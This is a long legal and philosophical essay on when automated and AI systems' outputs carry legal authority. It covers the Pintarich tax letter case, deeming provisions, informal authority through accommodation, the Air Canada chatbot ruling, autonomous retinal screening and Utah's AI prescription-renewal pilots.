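The first reason has become less convincing. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, cites a July 2017 count of 29 provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that allowed computers to make decisions. As agencies automate more of their correspondence, they will send more letters that no official has read.

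The second reason does little to reassure recipients, because the agency holds the evidence. Pintarich could compare the letter with what he remembered of the call, but he could not know whether Celantano had reached a conclusion, and his bank knew even less. Kerr pointed out that the bank had relied on the letter's assurance about the size of the debt when it lent money, and that it was not a party to the case.

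Kerr's test is therefore fairer to people who rely on good news from the government, but the majority's test can be better for people who receive bad news. If a faulty template produced a demand for money that no official had decided to make, the recipient could argue under the majority's test that there was no decision to obey. Under Kerr's test, the demand might stand until somebody challenged it. Few recipients could use this protection, though, because they would first have to discover that nobody had thought about their case.

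Kerr's test also has a drawback for the public. One bad template could waive interest for thousands of taxpayers, and the agency would need a legal way to undo the damage. A court could avoid this problem by protecting people who had relied on a letter without treating the letter as a decision. The judges raised two ways of doing so at the hearing. The letter might have been an offer that Pintarich accepted by paying, or the law might stop the tax office from going back on a statement he had relied on.

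Pintarich asked to add both arguments, but all three judges refused because it was too late. The tax office might have called different evidence if he had raised them at the trial. The tax office had already said that the further account statements it sent him should have warned him that interest was still running. Three of these arrived before he paid, though a debtor might well expect the account to show the whole balance until the debt is paid.

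Australia's highest court, the High Court, refused in October 2018 to hear a further appeal. Huggins calls this a missed opportunity to reconsider what counts as a decision. Senators then asked the tax office how people could trust its letters. Its second commissioner, Neil Olesen, agreed that the episode did not look good and said the office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable.

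### Whose decision the computer makes

Legislatures can settle the question with a deeming provision, a clause that treats one thing as another. Kerr's example was section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decision as the decision of a government agency. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 does the same for welfare. The Secretary, who heads the department, may arrange to use computer programs, under the Secretary's control, for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. A program's decision under such an arrangement "is taken to be" the Secretary's.

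Under section 6A, a decision can exist whether or not the Secretary has thought about the claim, and the section does not rely on a presumption that the Secretary has. Section 2 of the British Act of 1998 works in much the same way, by letting a computer issue a minister's decisions.

The provision under which Pintarich sought his waiver has no such clause, and having one might not have helped him. Celantano used the program to write a letter about a payment arrangement, and nobody had arranged for it to decide whether to waive interest. A deeming provision like section 6A covers only the decisions that someone has arranged for a program to make, not every sentence the program prints.

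In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a Senate committee, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) report that Australia had 46 provisions letting computers make decisions by 2024. Parliament had added them one at a time, and many had no safeguards. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the federal government's bills, now gives government departments a common starting point in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). The note says that a system needs express legislative authority before it can make an administrative decision under an Act.

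The note also requires the Act to name, by position or title, the person ultimately responsible for the decision, usually a minister or the head of an agency. The note first says that this must be a natural person, but then allows the agency itself to be named if it is a separate legal entity. Whether the Act names an office-holder or the agency matters little for validity, but a claimant may find it easier to get an explanation from a named office-holder.

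German law also requires a legislature or other rule-maker to authorise automated decisions first, but it does not have to treat them as if an official had made them. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, or VwVfG) has allowed automatic equipment to issue an administrative act entirely by itself if a legal provision permits this and the law leaves the authority no discretion or margin of judgement. An administrative act is a binding measure by which a public authority settles an individual case, such as a permit or a refusal. The act is attributed to the authority that runs the equipment, and a written act produced this way does not need a signature or an official's name.

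Section 35a does not itself permit any particular kind of automated act, so an authority that automates its parking permits, for example, needs another provision that allows it. A city council could not make a program's answers binding just by buying the program and announcing that they were.

Austria long took the opposite approach. Section 18 of its General Administrative Procedure Act required an authorised official to approve each written decision with a signature. For an electronic document, the official could instead use a procedure that proved the approver's identity and the document's authenticity. Austrian courts did not treat a document as a decision unless an official had approved it. An authority can form a view only through the people who act for it, and the approval showed that one of them had adopted the text as the authority's decision.

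Like the majority's view in *Pintarich*, the Austrian rule requires a person to be involved in each decision. But it requires an act of approval, which leaves a record in the file, so a court does not have to rely on what an officer remembers thinking. Celantano's letter would have failed this test too, because he did not approve its text.

Austria required a human's approval for ordinary permits, but its tax code presumes that approval for tax notices, which offices send out in very large numbers. A computer-produced notice with no signature counts as approved by the head of the tax office named on it.

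### Which decisions a computer may make

Germany's section 35a does not allow full automation where the authority has discretion (*Ermessen*) or a margin of judgement (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose the outcome, as when it "may" grant an exemption. A power like the one in *Pintarich*, to waive interest where this is fair and reasonable, would be a clear example. An authority has a margin of judgement when a legal term is so open that the courts leave part of its application to the authority, as they do with some assessments of examination candidates.

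The test in Section 35a depends on the law that the computer applies, not the type of software. Suppose a statute grants a fixed payment to every household whose roof a storm has destroyed, and allows a computer to issue the award. Section 35a might allow an AI system to judge the damage from photographs, even though nobody can fully spell out its method in advance, because the authority would have no choice about the payment once the damage was established. It would exclude even a very simple program that granted exemptions by a points table if the statute required officials to weigh each case.

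Germany's tax and social security codes allow a fully automated decision as long as nothing about the case gives a reason for an official to handle it. A taxpayer can supply such a reason by writing in a free-text field on the tax return, and the point raised there is then not processed automatically. This lets taxpayers ask for human attention before the decision, when it is most useful.

Australia's section 6A has no such limit, because it covers any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions. In newer, more cautious drafting guidance, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists decisions that call for judgement, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person or has made reasonable efforts, and tells departments to seek the Attorney-General's Department's advice before automating them. One danger is that the program will apply fixed criteria to cases that the law requires officials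 to consider on their merits. In law, the right official would still have made a decision, but a court might set it aside because nobody had exercised the discretion properly.

In May 2026 the government introduced a bill that went much further, on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with disabilities. As introduced, the bill let the head of the agency that runs the scheme use computer programs even for decisions that involved exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed this.

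The phrase about forming a state of mind seems aimed at laws that require an official to be "satisfied" of something. The waiver provision in *Pintarich* uses that word, and the majority noted that Celantano had not been satisfied of anything. The bill can provide that a program's output meets the requirement without assuming that a program can have a state of mind, just as a deeming provision treats the output as an official's decision.

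The government justified the change by saying that automation would help to provide "high quality, efficient and timely services". Brennan and colleagues agreed that automation could help the scheme, but argued that people should generally make the judgements about a disabled person's needs. They would have allowed an exception where automation clearly benefits the person affected. A computer could then approve support quickly, while an official would decide any case that might be refused. Officials would still have to guard against a program that granted too little support.

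They also objected to a clause that let a minister use regulations to add to the list of automated decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) had warned departments that parliamentary committees generally expect the Act itself to identify which decisions a computer may make. The Senate passed the bill on 18 August and the House of Representatives passed it on 19 August (Weisenberger, *Robodebt encore?*, 2026). It received royal assent the next day.

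### Who may correct the computer

If a computer's decision counts as the Secretary's, an official who spots a mistake may need legal authority to replace it. Some Australian provisions let an official substitute a new decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel asks departments to work out how the substituted decision fits with ordinary appeals, including whether the claimant can have it reviewed too. It also suggests considering whether some functions should not be automated, such as reviewing earlier decisions. If reviews were automated, a claimant who challenged an automated decision might receive only another automated decision.

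Australia's aged-care system is an example of people taking part in a decision without the power to correct it. Human assessors interview an older person and enter the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets the level of funding. The government made the tool mandatory in November 2025, and assessors could not override it. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that some people whose health had worsened were given lower levels of support. The department received 834 requests for internal review, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, began an investigation.

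The Senate then passed a bill requiring the tool to support the assessors' professional judgement, not replace it. *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a statement by Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, says that the government later made a concession, but only for results that are "clearly incorrect". That leaves the harder cases to the tool, such as those where an experienced assessor thinks the funding is too low but cannot call it an obvious mistake.

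Brennan and colleagues saw a similar problem in the NDIS bill. They wanted officers to be able to replace an automated decision with the "correct or preferable" one, a wider test than "clearly incorrect". They also wanted claimants to have the same appeal rights as if a person had decided. Santow, a former human rights commissioner who co-wrote the submission, warned that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review than human ones.

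Under German law, an authority that uses automatic equipment to make a decision must first take into account relevant facts that the person supplies, even if the automatic process would have missed them. The decision is then subject to the ordinary rules for administrative acts. It takes effect with the content the authority announced to the recipient, and if it is unlawful, it normally remains effective until the authority withdraws it or a court annuls it.

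The authority usually cannot withdraw an act that granted money if the recipient relied on it in good faith and has already spent the money. German tax law has its own rules on this, so the comparison with Pintarich is not exact. But the general approach deals with Pintarich's complaint better than either test in the Federal Court. The text the recipient received has legal effect, as Kerr wanted. The authority can correct a costly mistake, as the majority wanted, but the recipient's reliance counts against doing so.

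### Australia's proposals for a general law

Australia still has no general statute on automated decisions. The royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, recommended in 2023 that the government consider one. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation held from November 2024 to January 2025. The next public step came in July 2026, when the Australian Government promised in its *AI Consumer safety priorities* to "develop a framework" for automated decisions in federal agencies. The Attorney-General will lead the work. In that announcement, the government did not propose a bill, give a date or say whether the framework would be binding law.

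On 7 September 2026, Chaney introduced a private member's bill, which does not represent government policy. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a website that tracks Parliament, the bill would leave it to other Acts to give computers the power to decide. It would add conditions that apply across the federal government.

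The bill would require agencies to assess the risks before automating significant decisions and to explain the results to the people affected. Agencies could not automate discretionary judgements, except where the bill allows it. For high-risk uses, a person would have to be able to override the system. The bill would also preserve rights of review, let the Ombudsman audit systems, and create a public register of them.

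The register would fill a gap, because under a deeming provision a person may not know that a computer made the decision affecting them. The letter comes from the Secretary, and the decision is legally the Secretary's, so nothing has to reveal that a program made it. In January 2026 the Australian information commissioner's office published a check of the websites of 23 agencies authorised to use automated decisions. iTnews reports that only four disclosed using them, and none had published a policy on their use.

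The bill reached its second reading, the stage at which members debate a bill's main principles, on the day Chaney introduced it. OPAX lists its status on that date as before Parliament and records no later stage. Four of the five other bills OPAX lists under her name are no longer on Parliament's agenda.

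## Can an AI system gain authority because people accept its word?

A deeming provision gives a computer's decisions legal effect in advance, but everyday authority often starts less formally. When friends can't agree on a restaurant, one of them may pick a place and tell the others to find taxis. If nobody objects, she is in charge for the evening. An AI system might gain authority in the same way, because the people around it act on what it writes.

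### Authority without an appointment

Under Searle's theory, people could give an AI system authority by accepting its word, because a group can make someone its boss just by treating them as one. The status lasts only while people collectively recognise it.

The philosophers Francesco Guala and Frank Hindriks have a rival theory based on game theory. *Institutions, rules, and equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala 2015) describes institutions as "rules-in-equilibrium", meaning rules that people have reason to follow as long as others do. *A unified social ontology* (Guala and Hindriks 2015) builds on the idea of a correlated equilibrium, in which people let a shared signal guide what each of them does, and nobody could do better by departing from the pattern alone.

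Suppose an office has an AI assistant that comments on purchase requests. An employee must decide whether to order some equipment, and a bookkeeper must decide whether to set money aside for it. Each gains 1 if both act or if neither does, and 0 if only one of them acts. If both go by whether the assistant has written "approved", their choices always match, so each gains 1. If either went against the message while the other followed it, both would get 0. Neither has to think that the assistant is a good judge of purchases, since a coin toss that both could see would coordinate them equally well.

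Each of them follows an ordinary rule of conduct, either "if the message is 'approved', place the order" or "if the message is 'approved', set the money aside". Guala and Hindriks argue that Searle's constitutive rules can be derived from rules like these. People introduce a word such as "permission" for the whole pattern, and can then say that "approved" counts as permission. The word saves effort, but the institution could exist without it.

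Searle replied in *Status functions and institutional facts* that the reduction fails and that equilibrium theories cannot even pose the right questions about institutions. The reduction might leave out entitlement. If the bookkeeper in the office refuses to pay for an approved order, he breaks a useful pattern, but the employee will also feel that he has denied her something she was entitled to. A defender of equilibria could add rules about complaints and penalties, but these probably would not capture the entitlement itself.

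Rabinowicz (2018), in *Are Institutions Rules in Equilibrium?*, raises the different problem that some institutions have rules that are not in equilibrium and are not meant to be. An example might be a company spending limit that staff evade whenever they can. The limit remains the company's rule even if staff habitually ignore it.

### How an unchallenged speaker gains authority

Neither theory explains how recognition starts in a particular conversation, but a mechanism described by the American philosopher David Lewis might. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis (1979) compared a conversation to a baseball game with a running score. The conversational "score" includes what the speakers take for granted and what they are permitted to do. If someone says unprompted that all Fred's children are asleep, the remark is acceptable only if everyone takes for granted that Fred has children.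 Listeners who didn't know that he has children usually start taking it for granted at once.

Lewis called this accommodation. Within certain limits, and if nobody objects, making the remark brings about what it requires. Baseball has no such rule, so a batter who walks to first base after three balls still has only three balls.

Permission can follow a similar rule. In Lewis's example, a master tells a slave that some action is forbidden, and it becomes forbidden, which makes the statement true. This works only because the speaker is already the master. Langton (2015), in *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, adds a step for speakers who start with no authority. She uses Austin's example of a castaway on a desert island who tells another, "Go and pick up wood". Austin pointed out that the second castaway may reply that he doesn't take orders from the first. Langton argues that if he goes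 along with the order instead, his compliance puts the speaker in charge, as the order took for granted. This new authority allows the order to create a duty to fetch wood, and Langton thinks both changes happen at the same moment.

Accommodation can help give someone authority, because whether someone is in charge of a group depends partly on whether the group accepts it. In Fred's case, listeners can't make it true that he has children by assuming that he does.

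Witek (2013), in *How to Establish Authority with Words*, proposes a similar mechanism and concludes from it that the audience's response at least sometimes determines what kind of act an utterance is, whatever the speaker intended. This version is the most favourable to machine authority, because an audience could turn a program's output into an order even if the program intended nothing.

The philosopher Ishani Maitra applied the idea of informal authority to hate speech. In her example, a man on a subway train abuses an Arab woman and tells her to go home, and the other passengers' silence gives him some authority. Langton interprets this as accommodation, although Maitra does not use the term. Critics object that silence cannot be the whole explanation, because a gay man could shout the same thing at a straight man on a silent train without lowering the straight man's standing. The first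 man's words draw on an existing prejudice. Existing circumstances also help an AI office assistant, because the company installed it and put its messages in front of the staff.

### An assistant that writes "approved"

To apply Langton's account to the office, suppose that the company's purchasing policy requires a team leader's permission for anything over $500. The company installed the assistant only to summarise requests, but it tends to end its summaries with "approved". An employee asks for a $900 monitor and receives this message. The first stage concerns the assistant's authority:

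1. The assistant's message is "approved".
2. For the message to give permission, the assistant must have authority over purchases.
3. Until now it has had none.
4. The employee orders the monitor, the bookkeeper pays, and nobody objects.
5. The assistant now has the authority that its message required.

In the second stage, the message succeeds as a permission only if the employee may now order the monitor, which she was not allowed to do before. The assistant now has authority, so the employee may order it.

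A single purchase is weak evidence of all this. Suppose that after six months staff no longer ask their team leaders, new employees learn to "get it approved" by the assistant, and the bookkeeper sends back any request without the word "approved". The staff now treat the assistant's approval as necessary.

The assistant can gain authority without acting as if it were in charge. Caponetto (2022) argues in *Accommodated authority* that people can confer authority by asking for permission. In her example, a wife in 1960s New York asks her husband whether she may go to an audition. He has no legal or moral right to decide, but she treats him as if he did, and by answering he gains real power over her choice. An employee who types "Can I order a monitor?" may confer authority on the assistant in the same way. The husband could have told his wife that she didn't need his permission, and developers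 could likewise program the assistant to send employees to their team leaders.

Caponetto argues that people can gain only informal, local authority by accommodation, not a formal office. A woman who takes over the planning of a sailing trip cannot order her friends about in other matters. A woman who acts as the Queen of England does not become the Queen, however many people she fools. By the same reasoning, a chatbot would not become a registrar just because couples believed it was one.

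Her third limit applies to the monitor. If you ask me whether you may use a laptop that isn't mine, my "yes" gives me no rights over it. The money for the monitor belongs to the company, so the employee, the bookkeeper and the assistant cannot create a right to spend it by agreeing among themselves. The employee and the bookkeeper might give the assistant authority over something they are entitled to decide, such as who takes the last week of August off, if the company leaves that to the staff.

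It therefore matters whose silence step 4 refers to. If the team leaders and the finance director never saw the messages, they have not accepted anything. If they knew about the practice for months and let it continue, there is a better case that "approved" now gives permission. But then the assistant's authority comes from people who could have granted it openly, and the staff's acceptance alone would not have been enough.

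### Believing the assistant and obeying it

Even if people routinely follow the assistant, this may show only that they believe what it says. An employee could take "approved" to mean that her request is within the policy and the bookkeeper will pay. She would then be using the message as information, like a weather forecast, rather than treating it as the source of her permission.

Langton discusses a quack doctor who sells snake oil to a crowd. The crowd's acceptance can make him credible but cannot give him expertise. She thinks his credibility is still enough for "Drink my snake oil!" to create a local and defective obligation. This seems too generous to the quack, because a customer who learns that the oil is useless no longer has any reason to drink it. By contrast, a player whom the umpire has ruled out still has to leave the field after learning that the ruling was wrong.

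Caponetto's account of authority, which follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, suggests a way to tell belief and obedience apart. A directive from someone in authority replaces a person's own reasons for acting, so that she acts "because X said so". The difference therefore shows when people know that the output is wrong. Suppose the assistant approves a request that everyone can see is over budget. If the staff treat this as a glitch and ask a team leader, they were relying on the assistant for information. If the employee feels entitled to order and the bookkeeper feels bound to pay, they are treating it as having deontic authority. Counting how often people follow the assistant cannot separate the two, because people ordinarily behave the same way in both cases.

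Langton also describes a middle case, which she calls outsourced authority. Her castaways find a survivors' manual whose ink has washed away, and one of them remembers the text. When he announces that under the manual the first mate ought to pick up wood, his order gets its force from the manual, and only if he reports the text correctly. Much of what AI assistants write at work is like this. An assistant that writes "approved under section 4 of the purchasing policy" relies on the policy's authority, so if section 4 contains no such permission, the message has no authority.

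Ellefson (2025), in *Authority, accommodation, and illocutionary success*, questions whether accommodation is needed. She argues that a speech act can succeed without meeting every felicity condition, so an act that calls for authority can succeed without it. If she is right, people's obeying an order is no evidence that the speaker has acquired authority. Her argument may fit informal orders well, but it helps less with weddings and permits, because institutions can make authority a condition of validity even if speech acts in general can succeed without it.

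A related dispute is about whether robots have moral status, meaning that they matter morally for their own sake. On one proposal, people who say "robots have moral status" are making declarations that help to create that status. A critic, drawing on Kirk Ludwig's work, replies that a declaration either relies on an existing convention or is only a proposal, which takes effect if others accept it. The critic argues that no convention lets anyone settle a moral question by announcement, and that people in moral debates expect reasons. If the declarations are only proposals, there is little need to appeal to them, since people can come to accept new norms gradually without anyone declaring them.

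The same dilemma applies to the assistant. Its first "approved" relied on no convention, so it was at most a proposal. By the time the bookkeeper insisted on seeing the word, a convention existed, but the staff's habits had created it. Later messages could still give permission, but this suggests that Langton's account attributes too much to the first message.

The staff's convention is also subject to the company's own rules. If the finance director finds out and tells everyone that the assistant's messages don't count as approval, the practice has no official standing from then on, even if some people continue it. The company may still have to pay for what staff have already bought.

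### When the law protects appearances

The law of agency governs how one person can act for another. Under its doctrine of apparent authority, someone without actual authority still binds a principal, the person or organisation they appear to represent, if an outsider reasonably believed they were authorised and that belief came from something the principal said or did. In the 1964 English case *Freeman and Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties*, a director hired architects for his company as if he were its managing director. The board had never appointed him to that post but had let him act in it, so the company had to pay the architects.

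Apparent authority resembles accommodation, with one major difference. Langton's castaway gains authority by acting as if he had it, but in agency law the principal must have created or tolerated the appearance of authority. If an assistant tells suppliers it may sign contracts, that statement alone does not bind the company. But if the company lets the assistant place orders for a year and pays every bill, it may find it hard to refuse the next order. A court might not need the doctrine at all. It could treat the order as the company's own, since the common law has generally treated programs as instruments of whoever uses them.

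The protection covers outsiders who reasonably relied on appearances. The shop that sold the monitor would probably qualify. The employee would have a weaker case if she had read the purchasing policy.

Governments are harder to bind. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the US Supreme Court ruled against Idaho farmers whose wheat had failed. The federal insurer's local agents had told them the crop was covered, but the published regulations excluded it. The farmers understandably trusted the agents, and Pintarich understandably trusted his letter from the tax office, but their trust did not create the cover or the decision they thought they had.

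Public law also protects people who rely on appearances, through the de facto officer doctrine. If someone openly performs the duties of an office under an appointment that later proves defective, courts may uphold what that person did in the meantime. Otherwise, people would have to investigate every official's appointment before relying on a licence or a judgment. Dutch law similarly protects couples married by an unauthorised registrar.

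The doctrine normally requires an office that legally exists. In *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), the US Supreme Court held that bonds issued by a Tennessee board of county commissioners were void because the law that created the board was unconstitutional, so the commissioners' offices had never existed. An AI "minister" would face the same difficulty if no law had created its post. A machine that a city had installed in an existing registrar's post would be a closer case, because courts have sometimes upheld the acts of people who were ineligible for the offices they held. Such a ruling would protect the couples the machine had married without confirming the machine in its post, and the city would still have to remove it.

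### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, shows how a company can be liable for a chatbot's words although the chatbot has no authority. In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. According to the airline's chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket date. The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page on which the airline ruled out applications after travel.

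Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, bought full-price tickets there and back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The airline refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada told the tribunal it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline was as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for the information on an ordinary page of the site.

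The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the information was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless in giving it, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another.

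Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for the difference in price, plus interest and fees. The decision contains two addition errors, each of which reduced the award by $10. It understates what Moffatt paid for the two tickets and overstates what the outbound flight would have cost at the reduced fare. By Rivers's own method, the award should have been C$670.88.

Moffatt received roughly what the chatbot had led them to expect, but their claim succeeded because Air Canada had carelessly misinformed them and they had relied on the answer. If the chatbot had been able to grant a late reduction, Moffatt would have needed to show only that it had done so and that they had met its terms. A customer who received the same answer but already knew the real policy would have had no claim for misrepresentation, because they would not have relied on the answer. Air Canada's fare rules also stayed the same.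 Its representative had told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, and a traveller who asked after the correction could not have claimed a late reduction based on what the chatbot once told Moffatt.

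## Can an AI system make a diagnosis or write a prescription that stands by itself?

Most medical chatbots can describe a treatment but cannot authorize it, just as Air Canada's chatbot could describe a refund but not grant one. A patient can tell a chatbot about her cough and receive the right diagnosis and the name of the right antibiotic, but a pharmacist may not dispense the drug on that basis. American regulators have, however, given some official standing to a few systems with narrow uses.

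### Where a diagnosis gets its effects

A diagnosis has official consequences because rules refer to it. In the United States, state licensing laws allow only licensed people to practice medicine, which includes making diagnoses. Other clinicians read the diagnosis in the medical record and plan treatment around it. Insurers pay claims that pair a code for the patient's condition with a code for the service. Other rules specify who may prescribe a drug or certify that someone is too ill to work.

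Legislatures sometimes change who is on these lists. Until July 2022, only doctors could certify a fit note, the British certificate that an employee is unfit for work. Nurses, occupational therapists, pharmacists and physiotherapists can now do it too. The change gave a physiotherapist's judgement of a back injury a new official effect, though physiotherapists were no more skilled than before. A legislature could add a machine to such a list in the same way, but it would have to decide what the machine may certify and who supervises it.

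### Software that reads retinas

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness, but early treatment usually prevents this. Patients often notice nothing at first, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations, which many patients miss.

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. A clinic staff member photographs both eyes, and the software returns a result within minutes.

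Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) reported the main study in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff took the pictures after four hours of training. For comparison, specialist photographers took more detailed images, and a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's results.

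The trial measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. The targets, set in advance, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Among the 819 people with complete results, the system detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After the researchers adjusted for having deliberately recruited some higher-risk patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%.

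If a clinic screened 1,000 people, of whom 100 had the disease, then at those rates the system would refer 87 of the 100 and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 of the 900 people without the disease, so nearly half of all referrals would be unnecessary. That is tolerable in a screening test, because an eye specialist examines everyone who is referred, but the system's result alone would be a poor basis for laser treatment.

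If the images are good enough, the system is permitted to report either that it has detected more than mild retinopathy, with advice to see an eye care professional, or that it has not, with advice to screen again in twelve months. A negative result does not mean that the eyes are healthy, since the system does not look for glaucoma or tumours. People who already have symptoms such as persistent vision loss should see a specialist rather than rely on the system.

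The FDA cleared a second system, EyeArt, in 2020 and a third, AEYE-DS, in 2022. AEYE-DS now also works with a handheld camera. IDx-DR's maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells the system as LumineticsCore. Clinics use these products mostly in places where patients with diabetes already go for other care.

The United States has had a medical billing code for retinal imaging with automated analysis and a report since 2021. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, has paid a national rate for it since 2022. The clinic collects the fee and pays the software company. No doctor has to read the image before the clinic can bill.

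Digital Diagnostics also accepted liability for the system's diagnostic performance when clinics use it as the label directs. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the country, had called on developers of autonomous systems to accept such liability. The clinic is still responsible for screening the right patients and following up on the results.

The machine's reading therefore stands by itself in a limited sense. It is complete without a doctor's interpretation, and an insurer will pay for it, but it does not authorise any treatment.

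### Utah's prescription renewals

A prescription has a stronger effect than a diagnosis, because it permits a pharmacist to supply a drug that the patient could not otherwise legally buy. In January, the Utah Department of Commerce announced in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) that an AI system would take part in decisions about prescription renewals. Doctronic, which runs the system, already offered a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors.

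To renew a prescription, the patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, and the patient answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. If the answers fall within the system's guidelines, it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a renewal costs the patient $4.

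*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the original list at 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list excludes controlled substances but ranges from vitamin C to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The state later removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills.

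The legal basis is an agreement the parties signed in October 2025, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The office may suspend state rules for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. The waiver's first clause allows Doctronic to use its AI to "authorize the renewal" of a verified prescription to a pharmacist licensed in Utah. In the other clauses, the state's licensing division promises not to take action against the company for unlicensed practice, and makes a similar promise to physicians who lend their names to the renewals without dealing with the patient.

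The first clause matters most for validity, because a promise not to punish Doctronic would not by itself give its renewals any effect. It is less clear whose renewals they are. Under the first clause's wording, the company authorises them through its software. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a licensed physician as the prescriber of record, who approves each refill either directly or through a protocol physicians have set for the AI. On that description, the system is the physician's proxy. Once prior review ends, the physician will have approved the protocol but may know nothing about the patient.

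The office also assures patients that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the division's promise not to enforce rules on unprofessional conduct against the named prescriber. The standards may formally remain, but a physician's name is reassuring partly because the state can discipline her for signing carelessly. Patients still have the right to sue.

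### Reviews, insurance and early results

The agreement divided the pilot into phases. Physicians would review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions went to a pharmacy, review those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then check a monthly sample of 5–10%. The office has since tightened the first phase by requiring physicians to review 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before that group can advance. A good record with allergy pills, for example, no longer counts towards advancing blood thinners. The office must also approve each group's move to the next phase.

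The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* gives an update from about three months into the pilot, when nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where the system's decisions differed from the physicians', Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

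In May the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. TechTarget reports that the system escalated the other 28%. Physicians therefore disagreed with six or seven proposed renewals per 100 requests. Because the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, the office began an independent review. Agreement is also a limited measure of safety, because a physician who reads the same chat as the AI may also miss a stomach ulcer that the patient didn't report.

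The state requires companies in the programme to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or to insure themselves. Doctronic says its policy is the first of its kind. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, noted that courts have not decided whether the company bears the responsibility that normally falls on the doctor who signs.

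The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and it could continue after that only with a new decision from the office. In July, the company still expected to move soon to renewals without prior review.

### A first prescription for acne

Utah went further in autumn 2026 and authorised Nolla Health's system to diagnose mild or moderate acne and issue first prescriptions for it. The app can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or escalate patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne. Bruce (2026) reports a starting price of $4.99 a month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

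ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's planned stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The state's own description is stricter at the start. Two independent physicians must approve each prescription, and the pilot may advance only if they agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI misses no case it should have blocked.

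The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. The short list of approved treatments makes it easier to tell what the state has authorised.

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law generally requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law to administer such drug", and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether that allows an AI tool to prescribe. She also asks whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. If the prescription legally belongs to the physician of record, that may settle the first question, but not the second.

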